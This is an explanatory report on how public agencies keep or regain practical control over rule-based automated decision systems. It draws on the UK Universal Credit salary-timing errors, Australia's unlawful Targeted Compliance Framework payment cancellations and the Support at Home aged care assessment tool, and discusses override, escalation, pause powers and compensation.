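# Regaining practical control over automated decision systems once institutions depend on them

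## What control over a decision system consists of

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person or a case. Some apply fixed rules, such as a formula for a benefit rate, while others use statistical prediction, such as an estimate of how long a patient will need nursing care. Public agencies and firms use these systems to set payments, sort applications and pick out cases for closer scrutiny, and over the years they tend to arrange their staff, contracts and legislation around the software. Control over such a system means being able to change it, overrule its decisions or stop it while people still depend on the service it runs.

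### One claim, from payslip to payment

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. When an employer reports a salary electronically, rule-based software assigns it to the claimant's current assessment period (a month with a fixed starting date) and calculates the award from the claimant's earnings under the regulations. The Department for Work and Pensions then sends the claimant a notice and pays the award.

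This could go wrong for people paid monthly when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday. Their salary arrived early, so two salaries landed in one period. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes how the system then counted income twice in some months and not at all in others. The Upper Tribunal (2023) examined one claimant's file, which holds four such decisions, dated 28 February, 28 May, 28 August and 28 November 2020. Each put the claimant's entitlement at £0.00.

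A person might have stepped in at five points on this route. Someone could correct the earnings data, although in this case the data were accurate. Ministers could amend the regulation and have the software changed to match. An official, if given the power, could review the zero and replace it before it took effect. The department could pause decisions of this type while it worked out what to do. After the notice arrived, the claimant could ask for internal review, in which the same agency reconsiders its decision, and then appeal.

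On 22 June, in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the failure to provide another way of calculating four other claimants' earnings was irrational, as Hall explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* quotes one of the judges, who pointed out that the department had already refined the system many times “without fatally upsetting the computer”. Three days after the ruling, a minister told the House of Commons that the department would not appeal. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020) records that the department knew of around 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings, and that it found it hard to identify claimants. On 20 October, ministers laid an amendment that would let officials move a salary into a different period, according to Parallel Parliament's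 *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*.

The claimant in the tribunal file received the third zero award two months after the judgment and the fourth more than five weeks after ministers laid the amendment. A first tribunal refused the appeal in August 2021. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the Upper Tribunal set aside all four decisions as unlawful and left the department to decide the claimant's entitlement again.

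### Four kinds of control

Besides correcting the data, the powers that matter in a case like this are changing the system's scope, escalating a decision, overriding it and pausing the system. Each needs some mix of legal authority, access to the software, information, time and a fallback, which is the manual or simpler process that takes over when the software stops.

A scope change alters which cases, rules or decisions the system covers. Letting officials move the second salary was one example. Such a change requires authority over the rule, which a minister or Parliament may hold. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission Australia's federal bills, a system that itself makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and the provision has to set out which decisions it covers. Someone then has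 to change the code, usually through a change request, which is a formal order to a contractor or IT unit with its own price, queue and testing. How long this takes depends heavily on choices made years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), the main Australian guidance on the subject, identifies the technical design, the links with other IT systems and the ease of reaching each individual rule as factors.

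An agency also has to know which rule is at fault. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city where caseworkers assess welfare claims with the help of a rule engine called Avola. The city did not track error rates, and its impact assessment described errors as “so marginal that no number can be attached to it”. That may be true, but without a count nobody outside could check. The paper also describes a hypothetical scenario in which complaints are handled one at a time and never add up to a change request.

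Escalation passes a case to someone with more authority when the person handling it cannot or should not settle it. It needs little from the software, but it does need a named recipient with wider powers and enough of a record for that recipient to see what went wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects staff either to explain an automated decision adequately or to identify an escalation path for the customer. Escalating a case does not in itself correct the result. Australian assessors of home care for older people, for example, may refer wrong results to the federal department but may not change them, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Correction then depends on how fast the department answers and whether it can substitute a different result.

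An override is a staff member's power to replace the system's result in one case with another result that takes effect. Most of the difficulty is in making the new result take effect. If a caseworker records disagreement but the payment run still uses the original figure, the caseworker has not overridden the system. The law has to permit the substitution, the caseworker's screen has to accept it, and later systems have to use it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also asks officials who commission a bill to consider whether the affected person can seek review of the substituted decision.

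Control also depends on overseers' working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an overseer needs: knowledge that overriding is allowed, training that includes cases known to be wrong, no career penalty for overriding where managers measure throughput, and information at the moment of decision about how confident the system is and what drove the result. A legal adviser from a civil society group raised a similar concern about Avola, where caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check if they depart from the recommendation, while agreeing takes no extra work. Combined with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have led to doubt, these conditions may mean that a legal power to override is rarely used.

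Overrides matter most where the law gives discretion, the power to choose among outcomes after considering the person's circumstances, because a fixed rule cannot consider them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating discretionary decisions until they have independent external legal advice.

A pause is an order that the system stop making one type of decision while the rest of the service continues. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats stopping as an institutional practice and divides it into four questions: which functions can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt them, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a modest version for agencies. When a policy changes before the software does, an alert warns decision-makers, staff turn off the affected part, and a trained officer, whom the agency must already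 have, decides by hand and explains the decision to the applicant. An agency that pauses the granting of payments needs this fallback the same day, because applicants go without money until someone decides their claims. A pause on cancelling payments is less urgent because people keep their money in the meantime.

### How dependence forms

When a system goes live, the agency still employs people who used to do the work by hand and can tell when a result looks odd. Some of them retire or move, and their successors learn the job by using the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, about software agents, that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills that oversight requires. The argument is about the human overseer rather than the type of software, so it plausibly extends to a benefits office, though a caseworker who still meets claimants keeps more of the old skill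 than one who only processes cases from a queue.

If the software can handle 20,000 cases a month, managers stop paying for the staff who would otherwise handle them, and the caseload grows to fill the capacity. Returning to manual work then means recruiting and training people during a crisis.

Forms and laws are written to fit the software. Forms collect the information that the system can accept, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that narrow questions and labels can leave out information a decision needs without anyone noticing. Legislation can also give the system's output legal force. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the rules for Australian home care bar assessors from replacing the automated result on eligibility, funding or priority, even when it looks clinically inappropriate. Managers there cannot allow overrides just by changing a setting.

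Contractors often hold the code. Bizzomate, the firm that built Avola, now belongs to another company. The Dutch municipality keeps some control through a product owner who commissions and manages the work, but the people who can edit the software don't report to the municipality. An agency in this position needs contract terms on access, price and response time, agreed before it has to rely on them. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an agency that uses an outside provider is still bound by its own duties.

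Finally, other systems use the output. An eligibility result may trigger a payment, a letter, a debt or a check by another agency. Two databases may define "income" or "spouse" differently, so each link between them has to translate one definition into the other, and that translation may be undocumented. Under the Australian guidance, designers should make it possible to change rules without major rework at every interface. An agency that inherits a system without this flexibility has to find those links before it can safely change anything.

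### Powers on paper and powers in time

Formal control over a decision system is the official authority to change its outcomes, while practical control is the ability to change them in time to matter to the people affected. British ministers had formal control over the Universal Credit earnings rule throughout 2020, but claimants kept receiving awards of zero until at least the end of November.

The gap between formal authority over a system and practical control of it can last for years. In 2022 the Australian Parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling certain payments. The software kept cancelling them automatically until the head of the responsible department paused the decisions in July 2024, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. Parliament had as much formal authority over the payments as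 anyone can have, but the software did not follow its law for more than two years, and it took the department head's pause to stop the cancellations.

How much control a power gives over a decision system depends on when it would take effect. Someone with no income this month needs an answer within days or weeks. A right of appeal that restores the money eighteen months later is still worth having, but it only repays what the person was owed and can't undo the hardship of going without it. It also doesn't help people who never appeal.

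People can also have practical control without formal power. An assessor who is not allowed to change the result may still be able to change the answers that go into it. This may help the person being assessed, but it falsifies the record and hides the rule's fault from whoever could correct it.

### Ten reviewers and a thousand errors

An invented example shows how many errors case-by-case review can correct. A benefits unit receives 20,000 automated results a month, and 5% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. Its ten reviewers each have 140 working hours a month. At 30 minutes a case, they can examine 2,800 cases, or 14% of the total. If they choose these at random, about 140 will be wrong. If they detect 70% of those errors, they will correct about 98.

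The number of corrections equals the number of cases examined, times the error rate among those cases, times the detection rate. The unit can make more corrections by raising any of the three. Examining every case would take 10,000 hours a month, or about 71 reviewers, who would still miss 300 errors at the same detection rate. Halving the time per case would double the number of cases examined, but if hurried reviewers caught only 35% of errors, the unit would still make only 98 corrections.

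Choosing cases better takes less work than reviewing more of them. If reviewers had some clue to which results were suspect, so that one in five of the cases they opened was wrong, they would see 560 errors and correct 392. In Universal Credit, one such clue was two roughly equal salary payments in one assessment period, with a payday on a non-banking day.

| Arrangement (invented figures, per month) | Cases examined | Errors among them | Errors corrected or prevented | Errors remaining |
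|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, random sample | 2,800 | 140 | 98 | 902 |
| Ten reviewers, one in five selected cases wrong | 2,800 | 560 | 392 | 608 |
| Ten reviewers, perfect selection | 2,800 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| About 71 reviewers, every case | 20,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Faulty rule corrected | none | none | 1,000 | 0 |

Targeting has a drawback that the table does not show. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines what happens when an agency ranks people and serves them in order until a fixed budget runs out. Everyone above the cut-off gets the resource, and no one below it has any chance of getting it. Reviewers' time is such a budget. If the unit spends all of it on the most suspicious 2,800 cases, the other 17,200 have no chance of a second look, and an unfamiliar kind of error among them can go unnoticed for years. Setting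 aside 300 of the 2,800 slots for a random draw from the remaining cases would mean about 36 fewer corrections a month, but the unit would learn something about the cases it otherwise never opens.

The choice of sample also affects how to interpret the overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. With random selection it would be 3.5% here, below the system's true error rate because reviewers miss some errors. With the targeted selection it would be 14%, which would badly mislead anyone who took it for the error rate.

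If a single faulty rule causes all the errors, correcting it prevents all 1,000 a month. Reviewers cannot do that themselves, because it takes authority over the rule, a change request, testing and money. If the correction takes six months and the reviewers keep sampling at random, the unit will have produced 6,000 wrong results and corrected 588. The other 5,412 will still need remediation, which means finding the people harmed and restoring what they lost.

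Pausing the whole system would stop the errors at once, but ten people would have to decide 20,000 cases a month. If a manual decision also takes 30 minutes, the unit needs the same 71 staff as before. If the faulty rule affects only 2,000 identifiable cases a month, deciding those by hand takes 1,000 hours, and the ten reviewers have 1,400. They could therefore handle a narrow pause but not a general one, provided that the software lets staff switch off one part of the system and somebody has worked out which cases the rule affects.

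### What outside bodies can find and order

An ombudsman investigates complaints and can look for the pattern behind them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* describes the office's purpose as giving assurance about agencies and influencing improvement in government administration. The office relies on recommendations, which the government may or may not adopt. When it found the automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments contrary to law, the department accepted every recommendation. In the home care case, it recommended changing the law so that assessors could override the tool, and ministers replied that the government would consider the report, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. An ombudsman's findings also depend on what the agency wrote down. Dutch municipal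 ombudsmen can compel a city to cooperate, but Avola's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment without describing them.

Auditors examine a whole programme's controls, spending and records, and can show that nobody took a measurement that was needed. Inspectors can watch staff use a tool, sample case files and compare practice with the written instructions, so they are well placed to notice when staff don't use an available override. Both normally report and make recommendations, but leave action to the agency or the minister.

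A public inquiry can reconstruct how a system came about and who knew what, often with powers to summon witnesses and documents, but work on a remedy can take years to begin. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income. In 2023 a Royal Commission found that the scheme's heavy reliance on automated averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, as IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* recounts. Three years later, in July 2026, the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead development of a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

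Courts and tribunals can give binding orders. On judicial review, a court considers whether a decision was lawful. If it was not, the court usually quashes it and requires a new one, as in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pillay v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2026), a visa case that involved no automation. The new decision may lawfully reach the same result. A tribunal that reviews the merits can also replace the agency's decision with its own. The migration provision quoted in the High Court of Australia's *FEL17 v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), for example, let the tribunal affirm a decision, vary it, or set it aside and substitute a new one. This power is close to an override, but it is exercised from outside the agency and usually late.

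These orders bind the parties. The agency must apply a ruling on a rule's meaning or legality to everyone, but the judge does not edit the software or find the other people affected. The Court of Appeal had already ruled on exactly this problem, but the claimant with four zeros still needed two rounds of appeal to get the decisions set aside.

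## Australian unemployment payments after the law changed

Software was automatically cancelling some Australian job seekers' payments when a one-word change to an Act of Parliament made the practice unlawful in April 2022. The payments are subject to the Targeted Compliance Framework, a scheme of penalties the government introduced in July 2018 for people who receive income support while they look for work. Software runs most of the scheme by fixed rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains why the cancellations continued for more than two years after the change.

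### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

In return for income support, job seekers take on "mutual obligations" to agree to a job plan, apply for a minimum number of jobs and attend appointments. Someone who misses one of these without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After the third demerit, their employment services provider interviews them to check whether the job plan suits them. After the fifth in six months, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, makes its own assessment. If its officer finds that the person cannot meet the requirements, the demerits return to zero and the person goes back to the Green Zone. Otherwise, the person enters the Penalty Zone.

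In the Penalty Zone, a person loses one week's payment for a first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for a second. A third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. In mid-2025 the full payment for someone with a partner was A$715.10 a fortnight, so four weeks without it cost about A$1,430. A person leaves the Penalty Zone after three months without a failure.

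The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, runs the compliance software and is responsible for the whole scheme. Its Secretary, the most senior official, delegates many decisions. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 41 contracted providers at 1,486 sites write job plans, judge people's reasons for not complying, record demerits and suspend payments. Services Australia decides whether someone in the Penalty Zone had a reasonable excuse, and applies the penalty. It does not review demerits, and nobody can appeal its capability assessments, so a person can reach the Penalty Zone after five demerits and an assessment without a right to appeal any of them.

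### "Must" becomes "may"

Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 required the Secretary to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amending Act then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse also had to decide whether the penalty was the right response to the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

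Before the amendment, a Services Australia officer decided whether the person had an excuse and entered the result. If the officer recorded a failure without an excuse, the software cancelled the payment. The process stayed the same after the amendment. The second question should have come between the officer's entry and the cancellation, but the software had no step for it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software prevented officers from using their discretion, and that officers had not tried to use it. Neither agency had changed its procedures to instruct them to do so. Adding an option to the software would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

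DEWR did have legal authority to automate. Section 6A of the Act lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. It is less clear that a program can weigh someone's circumstances. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, quoted in the same report, says the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. It tells agencies to ensure that a system does not constrain a discretion or lead officers to overlook anything the statute requires them to consider. The current edition of the guide dates from March 2025, but the amended Act already required officers to make a choice in 2022.

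### How two agencies missed the change

Both agencies told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that they had changed no policy, procedure or automated process in response to the amendment, although they did update one legal instrument. DEWR explained that it had wanted the law "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The explanatory memorandum also said that no process changes would follow. But the amendment Parliament enacted gave officials a broad discretion, whatever DEWR had intended.

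DEWR's policy and legal teams together knew enough to spot the conflict between the new wording and the automation. But the policy team, which knew how the automation worked, thought the legal team knew too. The legal team thought the policy team understood what the new wording would require, and did not consider automated cancellations. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

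Services Australia came closer to catching the mistake. In April 2021, a month before the Bill reached Parliament, its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met on 27 April. In a follow-up email, DEWR repeated that it did not want to change existing processes and recorded its understanding that Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Ombudsman saw no further questions, and no record of how Services Australia had reached its view. Services Australia had, in a way, escalated the issue to the right department, but the people who answered had made the mistaken assumption themselves and were hurrying to finish a large Bill.

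Once the amendment was in force, quality assurance was the remaining chance to notice that the software did not match the law. DEWR tested new software releases against its business rules, the written specification that the code is supposed to follow. If nobody has updated the specification after a change in the law, unlawful software can pass such a test. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but they also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. In its guide, the Ombudsman asks agencies to base their tests on the legislation itself and to repeat them whenever someone modifies the system. A tester who did this would at least have seen the word "may" in the legislation.

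A software change requested in 2022 might still have taken years. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. After later policy changes, they found a second error with the same effect. Together the two errors affected 1,165 people. DEWR released fixes in August and September 2023, but the fixes caused a third error, which applied 99 wrong penalties to 73 people. By August 2025 the department had repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people for software faults, according to Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. Those repayments are separate from those for cancellations under section 42AF(2).

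### Ten months from warning to pause

External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while they were advising DEWR on a different issue. DEWR formally sought advice about it almost six weeks later and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, and the lawyers finished their advice in September 2024.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused as soon as it heard of the risk, but concluded that it knew enough to do so by March. In his view, the department had passed the risk to job seekers instead of carrying it itself. Natalie James, then Secretary, disagreed in a July 2025 letter, included in DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025). She wrote that she did not have advice based on all the relevant facts until July 2024, when she acted on her lawyers'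 "strong preliminary views". The number of decision points, decision-makers and IT systems had made it hard to trace how a cancellation came about. She also said she regretted that the delay had affected more people.

Her explanation is plausible, and it describes a practical problem with a system that few people understand from end to end. But the advice was still preliminary when the department acted in July, so the department did not need complete certainty to act. Waiting also risked far more harm than pausing. The software averaged about 37 of these cancellations a month. If they were spread evenly, about 350 happened during the delay from September to July, including more than 100 after the draft advice. If the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, an earlier pause would have let a few dozen people a month keep a payment that they would otherwise have lost for four weeks. The department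 could also have paused these cancellations without a manual fallback.

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, 985 unlawful cancellation decisions affected 964 people. Some accounts say 9,642 people, a misreading of the Ombudsman's first report, where the mark for footnote 2 directly follows the number 964. Of the people affected, 46% were First Nations people, who on average made up 16% of those using the provider service. Of all those affected, 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading.

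### What the first pause left running

The July pause covered cancellations for persistent failures under section 42AF(2). It did not cover section 42AM, under which a person whose payment is already suspended can lose it altogether if they do not meet a "reconnection requirement", such as attending a new appointment, within four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 45 more people whose payments the software wrongly cancelled under section 42AM after the July decision. The Secretary paused cancellations under that section on 24 September 2024.

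In late September DEWR also found that the software applied this rule incorrectly. It counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the notice telling the person to reconnect, which gave people two days less. The 45 people are probably a small share of those who lost a payment under section 42AM in those months, because advocacy groups put the normal number of such cancellations in the tens of thousands a year.

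DEWR made no public announcement of the July pause. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff about the problem on 27 November and mentioned the halt in quarterly statistics the next day. Letters to job seekers still described the old penalties. The Ombudsman saw one, dated 7 February 2025, that warned a job seeker that their payment might be cancelled after the next failure, although cancellations on that ground had stopped. DEWR did not publish revised guidelines for providers until June 2025. A pause in the software protects people's income, but someone who doesn't know about it may still skip a medical appointment to avoid a penalty.

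In March 2025 the Secretary also paused both payment reductions for persistent failures and cancellations for people who had lost a job through their own conduct. The welfare federation ACOSS (2025) reported that the problems behind these further pauses affected more than 10,000 people, and demanded that the government abolish the whole framework.

Providers continued to suspend payments, issuing 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people in the 2023–24 financial year. In the same year, 6,895 people received a financial penalty. A suspension stops payments temporarily and a cancellation ends the entitlement, but either can leave a person without the payment when rent is due.

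### Deloitte's review of the software

DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to compare the software with the department's policy and business rules. Deloitte finished in June 2025 and, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded that nobody could give assurance about the integrity, effectiveness or appropriateness of the decisions the system produced in its current form. The software had become increasingly unstable, and its logic did not match the policy or the legislation. Old design flaws and the unforeseen effects of successive changes had already harmed some people.

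Deloitte's conclusion went well beyond the missing discretion, because it meant that DEWR could not vouch for the remaining rules either. Resuming cancellations after adding one discretionary step would therefore have been reckless. The department accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations, the first of which was to keep cancellations paused until its systems complied with the law. James promised in DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) not to resume reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful.

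### Overturned failures and automatic suspensions

The discretion comes after a series of provider decisions, many of which Services Australia later rejected. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it investigated 18,170 supposed failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them, about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 21% of these rejections were due to a medical condition, and another 21% were because the person had confused the requirement with a similar one, for instance by turning up on the wrong day. In 7% there had been no failure at all.

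DEWR's desk reviews removed between 17% and 19% of the failures that had moved people towards or into the Penalty Zone. DEWR reviewed these cases because a penalty was near, so the rates do not measure errors across all demerits. They still show that talking to the person often changed the decision.

Services Australia's capability assessments had a similar result. Between July and September 2024 it carried out 3,820 of them for people with providers, and found that 51% of those people could not meet their job plan requirements. In about 60% of these cases, the main reason was information the person had newly disclosed. Services Australia objected to an earlier draft that described these findings as overturned provider decisions, because the assessment addresses a different question. That seems right, but the concern remains because the Ombudsman's investigators found that the background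 providers had recorded was often minimal and generic. The result therefore depended heavily on whether a person was able and willing to explain their difficulties to an officer they had never dealt with.

In the Penalty Zone, the software suspends the payment as soon as a provider records a failure. People in the other two zones get five business days to give a reason or reconnect before a suspension takes effect. Someone in the Penalty Zone has to make their case with no money coming in, so they have a strong reason to do whatever restores the payment fastest, even if they think the provider is wrong. The Ombudsman concluded that the process weakens people's ability to challenge a penalty and recommended considering the same five days for everyone.

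Services Australia, whose systems process the payment, did not accept this recommendation. It replied that suspension was a policy matter for DEWR to decide. DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department" in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), but this general acceptance did not commit it to a date for the five days.

The Ombudsman also doubted that DEWR was using the overturn rates to supervise providers. Over two years, DEWR had imposed one performance improvement plan, issued 11 warning notices and recorded seven contract breaches apart from privacy breaches. It asked 29 providers to explain inappropriate use of the framework, but only from May 2024. If a provider had too little data for a performance measure, DEWR's rules called for a "moderate" rating, which officially means the provider is meeting expectations.

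### Paying people back

DEWR first wrote to the 964 people on 5 June 2025, almost a year after the pause. It reviewed each decision under a scheme for losses caused by defective administration and chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an officer had used the discretion lawfully.

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, according to DEWR's reply in the second report. This averages about A$1,445 each, close to four weeks' payment. The department had recommended compensation for 651 people. For 603 of them, its own files had seemed sufficient. It asked another 361 people for more information, and 54 replied, 37 of whom it recommended for compensation. It added 11 more after a second look at the files. This left 313 of the 964 people, almost a third, with no recommendation.

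The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had made the error, yet people had to find evidence of their circumstances up to three years earlier, and DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a further claim, and by December nobody had done so.

DEWR's test has some logic, because the scheme pays for actual loss and some of these people might have lost their payments under a lawful process too. But the evidence needed to apply the test was missing largely because of the error itself. No officer had asked in 2022 or 2023 whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances, so there was often nothing on file about it. More than two thirds of the people who replied to DEWR's request got a recommendation. People with a strong case were probably more likely to reply,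 but it would still be unwise to assume that the 307 people who didn't reply had lost nothing.

### Robodebt and the missing safeguard

Parliament had foreseen some of this risk. The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument that would cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy, accessibility and freedom from bias in digital employment services. The Act set no deadline for making it. DEWR drafted the instrument and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023, then put it off because of the inquiry into Robodebt.

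Robodebt's income averaging was also rule-based. It spread a person's yearly earnings evenly across every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months and then claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, even those in which they earned nothing, and the scheme could then raise a debt against them for not declaring that income. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. Two of its 57 recommendations dealt directly with automated decisions. One was for the consistent legal framework mentioned earlier, which the government is still working on. The other was for the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such decisions.

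DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had deferred its own instrument to keep it consistent with this wider reform. The Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have made the instrument and revised it later, and that a delay of more than three years did not satisfy the Act. DEWR had therefore used a recommendation for stronger safeguards as a reason to postpone a safeguard that Parliament had already ordered. In July 2025 DEWR promised new consultation once its reviews were complete. On 19 October 2026 ACOSS's chief executive said in a joint statement that the framework was still not in place (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*).

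How much the instrument would have helped in 2022 is uncertain. DEWR said its draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the error. A version that required the department to test its software against the legislation could have helped more.

### What had resumed by late October 2026

Rebuilding took longer than the original delay. Garbutt-Young reported in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* that DEWR took the IT system offline in mid-2026 for a major upgrade that would last several months. According to the Shepparton News, Simon Duggan, who had become Secretary, told a Senate committee that the work was taking this long because of the "greater complexity" of making these elements lawful again. In August he announced in DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that the framework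 would return in stages, and repeated that each provision would wait until he was satisfied with both the decision process and the software.

Two provisions came back on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The department expects the rest to follow in early 2027, and People Matters (2026) reports that this phase includes penalties for persistent failures.

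| Provision | Effect | Paused from | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 42AF(2)(d) | Cancels payment for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Section 42AM | Cancels payment if the person does not reconnect within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
| Section 42AH | Cancels payment after loss of a job through the person's conduct | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Section 42AF(2)(c) | Reduces payment for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
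| Section 42AG(1)(a) | Suspends payment for refusing suitable work | After July 2025 | Resumed |

The discretion that officials failed to use in 2022 is therefore still paused after more than two years. The department has restarted a much larger power first. In their joint statement, the advocacy groups say that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in one year under the rules that returned in October. Unlawful cancellations under section 42AF(2) had averaged about 440 a year. The groups, which sit on DEWR's reference group for the framework, also say that the department has not answered their questions about lawfulness, and that callers routinely wait more than three hours for help with an unfair penalty. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) adds in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the restored rules allow cancellation without human oversight. If so, the wait matters because a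 call may be the first time anyone hears the person's reason.

The largest dispute is about the past use of these other powers. Economic Justice Australia, a federation of community legal centres, says its analysis found roughly 310,000 people whose payments had been cancelled illegally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledged concerns about section 42AM but did not investigate whether those cancellations were lawful, so his figure of 964 people neither confirms nor contradicts the larger one. He asked the agencies to apply his recommendations when they correct other errors in the system.

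DEWR's *Announcements* page lists a compensation process titled "Invite to claim approach". If this means that people must come forward themselves, many may not. In the first round, 307 of the 361 people DEWR asked for more information did not send any.

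## Australian home care assessment without an override

The software used in Australian home care has an override function, but the law does not let staff use it to change a person's level of ongoing funding. By contrast, the law on unemployment payments gave officers a choice that the software had no step for.

Support at Home is a federal program that pays for help such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that older people can stay in their homes. It began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. By 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had an ongoing package and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. New applicants go through the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire whose answers feed two algorithms. People who already had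 a package under the old program moved across without a new assessment.

### From an interview to a funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing pays outside organisations to assess older people. In December 2024 it awarded them five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the tool, which includes 11 clinically validated tests to use where they apply. The assessment can take three hours for someone with complex needs. Officials told a Senate inquiry that assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

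The classification algorithm turns the answers into a funding level in three layers, according to papers the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. It first works out what the person can do, and then how far their existing help meets their needs. Finally, it takes account of "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

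The Aged Care Rules 2025, made under the Act, set out the first two layers. The third layer consists of regression equations (formulas with weights estimated from data), which the Rules do not contain. The tool is therefore mainly rule-based software with a statistical component, and the same answers should always produce the same level.

There are eight ongoing levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Being placed one level too high or too low changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The article says the algorithm's designers should ideally have assessed a large number of people, recorded what care they needed and checked whether it worked. Instead, experts scored how much support someone with a given set of answers would need. The article adds that each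 of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors can also partly cancel out, so the number of tests is not enough to determine how inaccurate the levels are. Comparing the levels with the care people turned out to need would help, but the article says there is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long a person waits for funding. SocialMag reports one family's complaint to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Other families had similar trouble. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly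 underrated the urgency of rapidly worsening cases. This change helped only people with that diagnosis.

Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, which the algorithm does not use. Suppose an assessor notes that the husband who lifts his wife out of bed is about to have back surgery. If no question on the form covers this, the note may affect the wife's support plan but not the amount of money available for it.

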